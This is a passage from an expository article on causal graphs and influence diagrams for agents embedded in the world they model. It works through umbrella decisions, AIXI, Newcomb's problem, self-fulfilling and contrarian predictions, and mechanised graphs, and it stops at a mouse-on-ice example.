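# Causal graphs that contain the agent who uses them: cycles, self-prediction and ways to repair the graph

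## What a causal diagram assumes about the decision-maker

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that setting the first variable can change the second. Researchers in statistics, epidemiology, economics, philosophy and computer science use these graphs to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system. Decision theorists add a node for a choice that a person or machine has to make, then compute which choice leads to the best result.

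A causal diagram usually places the decision-maker outside the diagram, free to set one variable in it. This works well for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but badly when the modeled world also contains a copy of the decision-maker, someone who predicts its choice, or its own beliefs about what it will do. Graphs of these situations tend to contain cycles, because the agent's choice depends on its beliefs about the world, and part of the world depends on how the agent chooses. The ordinary tools need explaining first, because the problem lies in one of their assumptions.

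### Graphs, tables and interventions

A Bayesian network consists of a graph without cycles and one probability table for each variable. The table gives the probability of each value of the variable for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

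Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of xᵢ. This is the factorisation over parents.

If a causal graph has no cycles, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, its probability tables fix exactly one joint distribution, whatever numbers they hold. This is because one can list the variables so that every parent comes before its children, then draw a value for each variable in turn from its table, using only values already drawn. A graph with a cycle has no such ordering, and its equations may have no solution or more than one. For variables that can be 0 or 1, the equations X = Y and Y = 1 − X have no solution, while X = Y and Y = X have two.

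The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. It describes the grill with equations instead of tables, which makes the example a simple structural causal model. Such a model has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value from its causes and, in the general case, random noise. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and zero otherwise. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how much it cooks.

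Even without the equations, the arrows determine much of which variables carry information about which others. The test for this is called d-separation. It involves checking whether each path between two variables is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain (knob → gas level → flame), observing the middle variable blocks the path, so someone who knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame from looking at the knob. Observing the middle of a fork, where one variable causes two others, also blocks the path. A collider, where two arrows meet, blocks the path unless it is observed. For example, gas level and igniter both point into the flame, and they are independent until someone observes the flame. If that person sees that the flame is out and then learns that the gas is on, they can infer that nobody pressed the igniter. If every path between two variables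 is blocked, the two are independent given the observations, in every distribution that factorises over the graph.

So far the arrows need only reproduce probabilities, which several different graphs can often do equally well. A causal graph must also correctly predict the effects of interventions. Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, writes do(x) for setting a variable X to a fixed value x. On the grill, suppose the knob is at high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If somebody now forces the flame to low, "flame = low" replaces the equation for the flame and every other equation stays the same. The meat then comes out rare, while the gas level remains high. Someone who merely saw a low flame would infer that the gas was low, but the person who forced the flame down cannot infer this.

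In a network of tables the same operation deletes one factor:

P(all other variables | do(Xⱼ = b)) equals the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every i except j, with Xⱼ set to b wherever it appears as a parent.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also defines a softer version of intervention, which replaces a variable's probability table and may change its parents too. Neither version requires a human to make the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, meaning one from outside the system under study, with no essential connection to human action. When that process is somebody's decision, it is a substantial assumption that the decision comes from outside the system.

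### Adding a decision

Influence diagrams, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) credits to Howard and Matheson in 1984, have three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary random variables, decision nodes are variables whose values an agent chooses, and utility nodes measure how much the agent likes the outcome. An arrow into a chance node expresses dependence, and an arrow into a utility node shows what the utility depends on. An arrow into a decision node is an information arrow, which means that the agent knows the parent's value when choosing. If all the arrows are also causal, the diagram is a causal influence diagram. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, use these diagrams for machines whose surroundings change after the planning is done, such as a delivery rover that leaves the mild-climate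 city its model was built for. They treat each such change as an intervention on the environment.

The decision node has no table. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build this into their definition: every other variable comes with a function that fixes its value, and the decision has none until the agent selects one. What the agent selects is a decision rule, a function or probability table from what it observes to what it does. The decision rules of an agent taken together are its policy, so with a single decision the policy and the decision rule are the same thing. Write π(d | pa) for the rule. Putting it into the empty place completes the product,

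P^π(all variables) = (the product of the tables of all chance and utility nodes) × π(d | pa),

and the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network with one joint distribution and one expected utility. A different policy gives a different network. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected utility.

*Sequential Decisions*, a textbook chapter by Poole and Mackworth, works this out for someone who hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella. The weather influences the forecast, an information arrow runs from the forecast to the decision, and the weather and the decision together determine the utility. It rains with probability 0.3. The forecast is sunny, cloudy or rainy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on dry days, and 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6 on wet days. On a dry day, the utility is 100 without the umbrella and 20 with it; on a wet day, it is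 0 without the umbrella and 70 with it.

For each forecast f and each act d, the calculation sums P(weather) × P(f | weather) × utility(weather, d) over the two kinds of weather. For a sunny forecast and the act of taking the umbrella, the sum is 0.7 × 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0.15 × 70 = 12.95.

| Forecast | Take it | Leave it | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 12.95 | 49.0 | leave |
| Cloudy | 8.05 | 14.0 | leave |
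| Rainy | 14.0 | 7.0 | take |

Each entry includes the probability of hearing that forecast, so the expected utility of a policy is the sum of one entry from each row. With three forecasts and two acts, there are eight deterministic policies. The best one takes the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, and its expected utility is 49.0 + 14.0 + 14.0 = 77.0. Dividing the entries in the "rainy" row by 0.25, the probability of that forecast, gives the expected utility of each act after the agent hears it, which is 56 for taking the umbrella and 28 for leaving it. An agent who heard no forecast would do best to leave the umbrella at home every day, for an expected utility of 70, so the forecast adds 7.

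### The separability assumption

The figure of 77.0 rests on an assumption about the agent that is easy to overlook, because nobody would think of questioning it over an umbrella. It has three parts:

- The choice can be set to any value without changing the other mechanisms in the model.
- Nothing else in the model depends on how the agent makes the choice.
- The agent does not need to predict the choice in order to make it.

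Call this the separability assumption. Each part enters at a different step of the calculation.

Comparing the options within a row requires setting the choice freely. The values 12.95 and 49.0 come from putting first "take" and then "leave" into the utility function while keeping the weather and forecast tables the same. This is the do-operation applied to the umbrella. Hammond and colleagues remark that influence diagrams in effect model decisions as interventions, even where the arrows between other variables are only statistical. Some agents might carry an umbrella only when a sore knee makes them want a walking stick, and the sore knee might also make them more miserable in the rain. For such an agent, the umbrella never actually changes without the knee changing too, so the utility table for "take" describes the agent with a sore knee and the table for "leave" describes the agent without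 one.

In the original example, it makes no difference whether one sets the choice or learns of it. Observing the forecast blocks the path from umbrella through forecast to weather. The other path is blocked because it runs through the utility, an unobserved collider, so P(weather | forecast, umbrella) = P(weather | forecast). An observer who has already heard the forecast learns nothing more about the weather by seeing the agent leave with an umbrella. The equality depends on the forecast being the only thing that both influences the choice and is connected with the weather, so it can fail if the choice has a hidden cause.

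Adding up a column of entries to value a policy assumes that everything else is independent of how the agent chooses. The sum 49.0 + 14.0 + 14.0 uses the same forecast probabilities as the sums for the other seven policies. Everitt and colleagues state the general rule that a variable not downstream of the decision has the same probability under every policy. But suppose the forecaster knows the agent's policy and, whenever that policy is to take the umbrella only on "rainy", announces "rainy" on all the days that would otherwise have been "cloudy". The agent then carries the umbrella on those days too, and the policy is worth 49.0 + 8.05 + 14.0 = 71.05 instead of 77.0.

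The diagram gets the effect of the act right. If somebody had forced the umbrella into the agent's hand one morning, the forecast would have been the same, because the forecaster responds to the agent's policy. An experiment that assigned umbrellas by coin toss would miss the policy's effect on the forecast. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the corresponding point about experiments in general. Anyone who estimates the effect of an act by assigning it at random has to do so as an outsider, so that no predictor inside the system could have foreseen the assignment and acted accordingly. One remedy, used in that paper and by others, is to give the decision rule its own node, called a mechanism variable.

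The third part applies when the agent maximises expected utility. The agent can see that 14.0 is more than 7.0 without estimating how likely it is to take the umbrella. Once the problem is solved, one can work out that an agent with the best policy carries an umbrella on a quarter of all days, but the agent doesn't need this number to find the policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their models differ from influence diagrams in this respect. Because they put a probability distribution on the decision, they have to specify what happens to that distribution when the agent computes expected utility, which isn't necessary in an influence diagram.

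### Agents outside the model and agents inside it

Much of the theory of artificial intelligence makes the same assumption on a larger scale. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call a model dualistic if the agent is distinct from the environment, influences it only through actions, and the environment contains no other information about the agent. They consider such a model accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game.

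The purest dualistic agent is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that Marcus Hutter proposed as a standard for general intelligence. At each step k, out of a lifetime of m steps, it takes the action

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers all programs q that, given the actions a₁ … aₘ as input, print the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. Its weight halves with every additional bit of its length ℓ(q), so that simple environments count for more. The sums average over what the agent may observe and receive, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step.

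Separability is visible in AIXI's notation. Actions enter the program as inputs, so any action can go in. The program receives no information about how the actions were selected, and no term gives the probability of an action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can affect its policy. Even without this assumption, AIXI could not be among its own hypotheses, because every environment it considers is computable and AIXI is not.

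*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her action is one more fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is not obvious what it means for her to choose it as better than the others. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these features as separate. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear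 where the agent's output channel ends.

Missing channels and self-knowledge cause the most trouble for someone drawing a causal graph. If the agent has copies, setting "the agent's choice" may mean setting one variable or several. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take some action, it assigns that action probability zero, and it has to divide zero by zero if it evaluates actions by conditioning on them.

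Everitt, Leike and Hutter draw a graph for an agent in Emmy's position, which they call the physicalistic model. For a single decision it has three variables: a hidden state s, an action a and a percept e, meaning what the agent receives in return. The distribution factorises as

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

The new element is the arrow from the hidden state s to the action a. The hidden state contains information about the agent that the agent itself lacks, and it influences both the action and its outcome. An action is then a way to change the world and also evidence about it. Their example is somebody who looks at cat pictures online, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be a sign of bad air in the room. Suppose the air is bad half the time, and the person looks at cat pictures with probability 0.8 in bad air and 0.2 in good air. Learning that the person is looking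 at them should raise one's probability of bad air from 0.5 to 0.8. Under do(look), it stays at 0.5 because looking at the pictures does not affect the air. The graph does not determine which of the two probabilities the person should use when deliberating, and decision theorists disagree about it.

In this model, the agent's beliefs also include a self-model, the table P(a | s), which predicts the agent's own actions. The model therefore replaces the third part of separability with a technical condition that every action must have positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not condition on it. But Everitt, Leike and Hutter take the agent's actual policy to be deterministic, so the agent is always uncertain about actions that its own program determines. They acknowledge this mismatch and set it aside because they are interested in planning, not in modelling errors.

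Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, distinguish decoupled agents from embedded ones. Decoupled agents hold beliefs about environments that may contain other agents but never themselves, while embedded agents hold beliefs about whole universes made up of their own policy and the environment. An embedded agent therefore predicts its own actions too, and treats them as evidence about what similar agents will do. Several AI systems may be similar because they share a base model or because they independently arrived at the same solution to a task. Wyeth and Hutter find a related effect when they rebuild AIXI to predict actions and percepts jointly. Hypotheses that gave a high probability to the actions the agent took gain weight, so the agent's own behaviour changes its beliefs about which environment it is in.

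### Three test problems

Decision theorists have a small stock of problems in which separability fails in a clean way. The following statements come from MacDermott and colleagues.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose earlier forecasts were correct 99% of the time has already prepared the opaque box. It put the million inside if it expected you to one-box and left the box empty otherwise. Depending on the prediction, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or nothing, and two-boxing yields $1,001,000 or $1,000. A Bayesian network can represent the correlation with an arrow from decision to prediction, but that arrow is not causal, because the prediction came first. The reverse arrow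 would not be causal either, because changing the prediction would not change what you do. A causal graph needs a common cause of both, such as your disposition to take one box or two.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter argue that this structure is common, although nobody has built such a predictor for the boxes. It arises whenever an action is evidence about a state it does not cause, as when employers predict whether their employees will be trustworthy. If the stakes are high enough, the predictions only need to be slightly better than chance.

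The transparent version has the same boxes and sums of money, but you can see into both boxes before you choose. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would one-box on seeing it there. The diagram now has an information arrow from the prediction to the decision. The prediction concerns one entry in your decision rule, what you would do on seeing a full box, and this entry exists even when the box is empty.

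In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and an opponent each choose to cooperate or defect. Your preferred outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and finally cooperating while the other defects. Only the order matters in this version of the problem, so payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would fit. You can see that your opponent is an agent with source code identical to yours, and you know that the code will compile into the same policy for both of you, but you can only find out what that policy does by deciding. The two choices are connected by the shared code, without a predictor or any signal between the players.

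## Finding the loop and telling what kind it is

None of these three problems, as stated, requires a cycle in the graph. A first draft of the graph can still contain one, because it is easy to put two things into one node, such as what the agent does and what it would do, or this year's value of a variable and next year's. Other cycles remain however the nodes are relabelled. Each kind of cycle needs a different repair, so it helps to identify which kind the graph contains.

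### Questions to ask of every variable

MacDermott and colleagues require each variable in a causal model to come with a way to measure it and a way to set it. Once both are specified, the model gives a definite probability distribution for every combination of interventions. These operations are obvious for most variables, but not for a node labelled "the agent's policy". In the twin prisoner's dilemma, setting your policy could mean changing what your source code compiles into on your own machine, which leaves your twin's policy unchanged. It could also mean changing what the code compiles into wherever it runs, which changes your twin's policy too. These two meanings give different graphs with the same labels, so it helps to write the operation next to the node's name.

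Ismael (2025), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, distinguishes two ways a measurement can affect what it measures: disturbance and interference. Opening the fridge to see whether the light is on disturbs the light, and connecting a pressure gauge to a tyre lets out some air. In both cases, the light or the tyre was in a definite state beforehand, and that earlier state can have its own node. A published election forecast that sways voters is interference, because the result has no settled value apart from the forecast. A loop is likely when a report about a variable is also one of its causes.

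It remains to ask what a variable responds to: the agent's act, its decision rule, or the computation behind the rule. Three imaginary experiments separate these:

- Force the act at the last moment and leave the rule alone. How wet the umbrella owner gets will change, so it depends on the act.
- Change the rule, but force the same act as before. The forecaster who knows the umbrella policy will now announce something else, so the forecast depends on the rule.
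- Change the program everywhere it runs. A twin's choice responds to this, though it did not respond when somebody changed only your act or your copy of the rule, so it depends on the computation.

Once the arrows are drawn, you can find the cycles mechanically by repeatedly deleting every variable that has no incoming arrow, along with its outgoing arrows. If this deletes the whole graph, there were no cycles. Otherwise, repeatedly deleting every variable that has no outgoing arrow, along with its incoming arrows, leaves only the cycles and any paths from one cycle to another.

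### Four kinds of loop

Feedback over time is the easiest kind of loop to deal with. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes an insurance agent who refuses collision cover to a driver because of a very bad record. The driver realises what the insurer expects and may therefore take more care. If the graph has a single node for the driving record, it contains a cycle from the record to the refusal to the driver's care and back to the record. If each year's record has its own node, the arrows run from last year's record to the refusal, then to this year's driving and this year's record, so there is no cycle.

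Adding dates works here because the insurer used only information about the past. If the insurer's expectation about this year were always correct and the driver always heard it, the expectation would have to match a record that it helps to bring about. Dates wouldn't remove this difficulty, even though every event would still have one. A prediction that reaches the agent before the agent acts therefore creates a separate kind of loop.

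Decision rules can also adjust to each other. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson borrow an example from Lewis F. Richardson's work on arms races, in which the arms each nation requires depend on how many the other has. Suppose each wants 50 missiles plus half as many as its rival. Then both are satisfied with 100 each. If one nation wants to match its rival and the other wants ten more than its rival, no pair of numbers satisfies both. As long as the nations respond year by year to the missiles they can count, this is feedback over time. But if each settles on a standing rule in light of the other's rule, neither rule comes first. The twins' rules could depend on each other in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues mention mutual causation between the two policies in a footnote, and avoid it by modelling the world from one agent's point of view. Such cycles are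 visible in a relevance graph, which shows which decision rules matter to the choice of which others.

Shared code, or any other shared cause, produces no cycle, so the deletion test doesn't detect it. Suppose an outsider thinks each twin is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the choices were independent, each of the four combinations would have probability 1/4. Because the twins run the same code, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 1/2, and the mixed outcomes have probability 0. A graph that omits the common cause gives the wrong probabilities. Even the correct probabilities don't determine whether such an agent controls one copy or both. For Demski and Garrabrant, that depends on where the agent draws the boundary around itself.

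### An announced prediction, worked through

An agent chooses between two acts, 0 and 1, after hearing a prediction P of its choice D. If the predictor is always accurate, P = D. The agent has a decision rule f, so D = f(P). Substituting one equation into the other gives

P = f(P),

which is how Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the problem. A consistent outcome is a pair (P, D) that satisfies both equations. With two possible announcements and two acts, there are four deterministic rules.

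| Decision rule | Act on hearing 0 | Act on hearing 1 | Consistent outcomes (P, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Conforming | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Contrarian | 1 | 0 | none |

The two constant rules cause no difficulty. An agent that always chooses 0 ignores the announcement, so the predictor can correctly announce 0. The contrarian agent does the opposite of whatever the predictor announces, so neither announcement can be correct.

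A usable model should yield exactly one probability distribution for each policy. The model of the contrarian agent yields none. Allowing random outcomes does not help, because accuracy requires P = D with probability 1, while the agent's rule requires P ≠ D with probability 1. Even variables in the graph that have nothing to do with the agent, such as tomorrow's weather, have no probability, because there is no joint distribution from which to compute one.

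For the conforming agent, too many distributions satisfy both equations. The outcome (0, 0) can have any probability q, with (1, 1) having the rest. If act 1 is worth $100 and act 0 nothing, the policy's expected value is 100 × (1 − q) dollars, which can be anything between $0 and $100. The model doesn't specify which of two correct announcements the predictor will make. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, illustrates both failures with an oracle that displays its answers. If someone asks what answer the oracle is about to display, any reply will be true, so knowledge of the world doesn't determine which reply it should display. If someone asks whether the oracle is about to display "no", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct.

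With three acts there are 27 deterministic rules, of which 8 have no consistent outcome, 12 have exactly one and 7 have more than one. As the number of acts grows, the share with none approaches 1/e, about 37%. Most rules therefore have at least one consistent outcome, whereas Rummens and Cuypers write that equations of the form P = f(P) generally have no solution and treat the conforming agent as an exception. But nobody picks an agent's rule at random, and an agent who resents the predictor will be contrarian however rare such rules are.

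The trouble comes from the equation P = D, which requires the announced prediction to match the act but leaves out how the predictor arrives at it. Rummens and Cuypers consider a deterministic world in which the prediction comes before the act, and the initial state and laws fix both. This gives two equations for two unknowns. Adding P = D gives a third equation but no new unknown, so the equations may be inconsistent. An external observer's forecast is not part of that world, so it adds an unknown along with the equation, and the observer can always be right.

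The example also suggests a way to remove the loop. Suppose a predictor that finds no unique solution prints 0 by default. The contrarian agent then does 1, so there is exactly one outcome, and the prediction is wrong. The conforming agent does 0, and the prediction is right. The graph now has an arrow from prediction to act but none from act to prediction.

### Accuracy rates that cannot both hold

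The same failure occurs in versions of the transparent Newcomb problem where the predictor forecasts the act itself and fills the second box if and only if it expects you to one-box. You can then infer the forecast by looking at the box. MacDermott and colleagues consider a contrarian agent that one-boxes if and only if the million is absent, so every forecast about it is wrong.

Lowering the predictor's accuracy from 100% to 99% doesn't make the problem consistent. An accuracy of 99% means that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases where it two-boxes. But the contrarian agent one-boxes only when the box is empty and two-boxes only when it is full, so both figures are 0%. If the predictor always filled the box, the agent would never one-box, so the first figure would be undefined, but the second would still be 0%.

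The two rates restrict agents that act with some randomness as well. Let a be the probability that the agent one-boxes on seeing the full box, and b the probability that it one-boxes on seeing the empty one. The rate for one-boxing makes "full box, one-boxing" 99 times as probable as "empty box, one-boxing". The rate for two-boxing makes "empty box, two-boxing" 99 times as probable as "full box, two-boxing". Multiplying the two ratios cancels the unknown probability that the box is full, which leaves

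[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)] = 99 × 99 = 9,801.

An agent that one-boxes 99% of the time when the box is full may therefore one-box only 1% of the time when it is empty. The predictor's accuracy almost completely determines the agent's decision rule, even though it seemed to describe only the predictor's skill.

MacDermott and colleagues stress that the probabilities in this arithmetic already conflict before anyone claims that the decision causes the prediction or the reverse. In the graph, the conflict appears as a cycle. The accuracy rates form a table for the prediction given the act, which requires an arrow from act to prediction, and the agent's rule is a table for the act given the prediction, which requires an arrow back. Meacham, whom they cite, avoids the conflict by forbidding agents to follow such rules. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to let the prediction depend on the decision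 rule instead of the act, which makes any table for the prediction compatible with any rule.

### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers first argued about contrarian agents in the 1960s, mostly because of free will. The puzzle is now called the paradox of predictability.

MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a scientist who observes your brain and writes down what it is about to do. If the description concerns your metabolism, reading and believing it makes no difference. If it concerns your breathing, the excitement of reading may change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that. For example, if reading a figure of r breaths per minute makes you breathe at a rate of 12 + r/4, a figure of 16 comes true. MacKay argues that no such allowance is possible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because that part would already have to be in the state that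 reading the description produces. The scientist's forecast of your decision is valid as long as it stays secret, but you would be wrong to believe it.

This is too general. The breathing example works because a quantity that stays within fixed limits, and responds continuously to what somebody announces, always has at least one announcement that comes true. A choice between two acts doesn't vary continuously, so it may have no such announcement, but sometimes it does. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps. They also reject the notion of truth in MacKay's argument, on which a forecast is true only if revealing it and believing it would not change the event.

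In Scriven's version, the prediction isn't announced. The chooser gets a bonus for surprising the predictor, and Scriven calls the chooser "contrapredictive" if the bonus exceeds the gap between the best and the worst option. With options worth 10 and 4, a bonus of 7 is enough, because the worse option is worth 11 when it comes as a surprise. The chooser also has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies. If it implied that the chooser would take a certain option, the chooser would work this out and take another, making the implied prediction false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. This is a stronger claim than that the predictor must keep quiet: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

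This version starts with only shared information, which is a common cause, but it has the structure of an announced prediction because the chooser can recompute what the predictor computed.

Lewis and Richardson reply that Scriven assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. If the predictor can't finish, its failure only shows that it lacked computing power, and a chooser that can't finish doesn't know the prediction, so it cannot violate it. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, as with the armaments, and Scriven gives no reason to think that any pair of amounts is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson grant that for every predictor there is some chooser who can defeat it, but they deny that any single chooser can defeat every predictor. They add that reversing its answer at the last moment wouldn't help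 the predictor, because the chooser duplicates whatever answer is final.

This is a good objection to Scriven, but it doesn't apply to an announced prediction. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to give its answer at a fixed time, well before the act. A contrarian who has heard the answer has nothing left to calculate, so giving the predictor more speed or memory makes no difference.

Such an agent can still be perfectly predictable. Someone who knows that the predictor will print 0 by default can write "1" on a piece of paper, hide it, and be right. The predictor can also compute the whole course of events in advance, but it still can't print the correct number, because printing a 1 would bring about a 0. Scriven accepts that onlookers can predict the choice too, unless the chooser also wants to surprise them and knows what they know. Even then, a chooser with n options can falsify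 at most n − 1 different predictions at once, so if there are two options and two predictors disagree, one of them will be right.

The recent debate is about why no predictor inside a deterministic world can always succeed. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst uses an easily built box that lights its red lamp when it receives the prediction "green" and its green lamp when it receives "red". Ismael argues in a 2019 paper that the predictor cannot know enough, because in relativistic physics no earlier place and time has in its past all the events that together fix a later one. Dorst finds this inadequate and defends an earlier proposal of Ismael's, that laws of nature are patterns in the whole of history, so a predictor with such a box in its future cannot yet know them. The modeller can leave this question open, since both accept that a working box cannot receive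 a correct prediction of which lamp it will light.

Philosophers disagree just as much about what the paradox implies for free will. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses it to argue against scientific determinism, while Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that it shows free will to be compatible with determinism. A computer program can be contrary too. Rummens and Cuypers point out that one can output 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

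Most predictions affect what they predict too little for the loop to matter. Rummens and Cuypers observe that calculating the orbit of Jupiter exerts some gravitational pull on the planet, but astronomers can ignore it and leave the arrow out of the graph. Ismael puts forecasts of New Zealand's tides in the same class, but counts elections and the stock market among the things that predictions can affect enough to matter. When the arrow has to stay in the graph, the repair depends on the kind of loop.

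| Kind of loop | How it shows | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback over time | A variable is among its own causes until each of its values has a date | Draw one node per period, or keep the cycle and solve for a steady state if only that matters |
| Mutual adjustment of decision rules | The best choice of each rule depends on the other, and dates do not put one first | Give each decision rule a node and look for cycles among the rules |
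| Prediction that reaches the agent before it acts | The prediction has to match the act, and the act responds to the prediction | Let the prediction depend on the decision rule, or specify how the predictor works, including what it announces when nothing it could announce would come true |
| Shared code or shared cause | There is no cycle; forcing one agent's act leaves the other's unchanged, but learning of one changes the probability of the other | Add the common cause as a node, then settle whether the agent's choice sets one copy or all of them |

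## Splitting the decision into a rule and an act

When one node has several meanings, the usual repair is to give each meaning its own node. An agent's choice can be split into one node for each year's act, into an act and the rule behind it, or into a rough description of the act and the movements that carry it out.

### Splitting by time

Take the two nations that each want 50 missiles plus half as many as the rival. If they respond to last year's count, each year can have its own pair of nodes, x for one nation and y for the other:

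xₜ₊₁ = 50 + yₜ/2 and yₜ₊₁ = 50 + xₜ/2.

Every arrow now runs from one year to the next, which modellers call unrolling the loop. If both nations start with nothing, each has 50 missiles after one year, 75 after two and 87.5 after three, and the numbers approach 100, the solution to the cyclic equations. Unrolling also gives an answer when the cyclic equations have no solution. For example, if one nation matches its rival and the other wants ten more than its rival, both arsenals keep growing by ten every two years.

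An unrolled graph has exactly one distribution, but the modeller has to supply starting values, which can matter a great deal. For example, unrolling the equations X = Y and Y = X gives two variables that keep their starting values if these are equal and swap them forever if they differ.

The graph also becomes much larger. A graph that follows two nations month by month for twenty years needs 480 nodes, although every month can use the same equations if the nations' habits don't change. The time step must be no longer than the fastest response in the system. If each nation can respond to the other within a month, a yearly graph needs arrows in both directions within the same year, which creates a cycle again.

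Unrolling the graph over time doesn't help when a prediction concerns the act the agent is about to choose, because the announcement already comes before the act. A modeller could remove the cycle by having the predictor announce the agent's previous act. A contrarian agent would then alternate between 0 and 1, and every announcement would be wrong. That graph is consistent, but its predictor only reports the previous act, whereas the original predictor was supposed to be right about the coming one.

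### Giving the rule its own node

For predictions of this kind, it helps to separate the act from the decision rule. A mechanised graph makes this separation for every variable by pairing each ordinary variable V with a mechanism variable Ṽ, which represents how V depends on its parents. The mechanism of a chance variable is its probability table, and the mechanism of a decision is its decision rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines these graphs so that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism parent. Cycles are allowed among the mechanism variables but not among the ordinary ones.

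The idea is about twenty years older than this definition. Kenton and colleagues credit the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 2002 drew graphs with a parameter variable attached to each ordinary variable. Dawid acknowledged that the parameters could be linked, but did not study the links. Hammond and colleagues added links between them for games, because agents choose their rules based on the payoffs, the probabilities and one another's rules. The version in *Discovering Agents* does not label variables as decisions or utilities, so that an experimenter can find out which are which.

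Someone who already has an ordinary influence diagram can mechanise it as follows:

1. Add a mechanism node for every variable, with an arrow from the mechanism to its variable.
2. For each decision rule, go through the other mechanisms and ask whether the best rule could change if only that mechanism changed. If so, draw an arrow from the mechanism to the rule. This relation is strategic relevance, and one can read it off the original diagram with a d-separation test.
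3. Ask whether any other mechanism responds to a decision rule or to some other mechanism, and draw those arrows too.

The third step goes beyond the procedure that Kenton and colleagues prove correct, because they assume that only decision rules respond to other mechanisms. The definition by Hammond and colleagues likewise permits arrows between mechanisms only if they end in a decision rule. But if a predictor has studied the agent, the graph needs an arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor's mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues allow such an arrow.

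Leaving out such an arrow can reverse a conclusion about safety. Everitt and colleagues considered a content recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. The prediction uses a model of the user's original opinions, so in the influence diagram the user's later opinions don't affect the reward. They concluded that the system has no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the click predictor came from, which the influence diagram doesn't show. If its developers fitted it to the behaviour of past users, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictor, and therefore the system's best rule.

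If we can experiment on the system, we can find the arrows directly. For each ordered pair of nodes, we vary the first while holding all nodes outside the pair fixed, and check whether the second responds. This gives the correct graph, even if it has cycles.

### A mouse on ice

The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

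A mouse that goes right can succeed in two ways: it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. If q changes to 0.1, these two numbers trade places and the best rule is to go left.

| | Cheese mostly right (q = 0.9) | Cheese mostly left (q = 0.1) |
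|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Go left | 0.30 | 0.70 |

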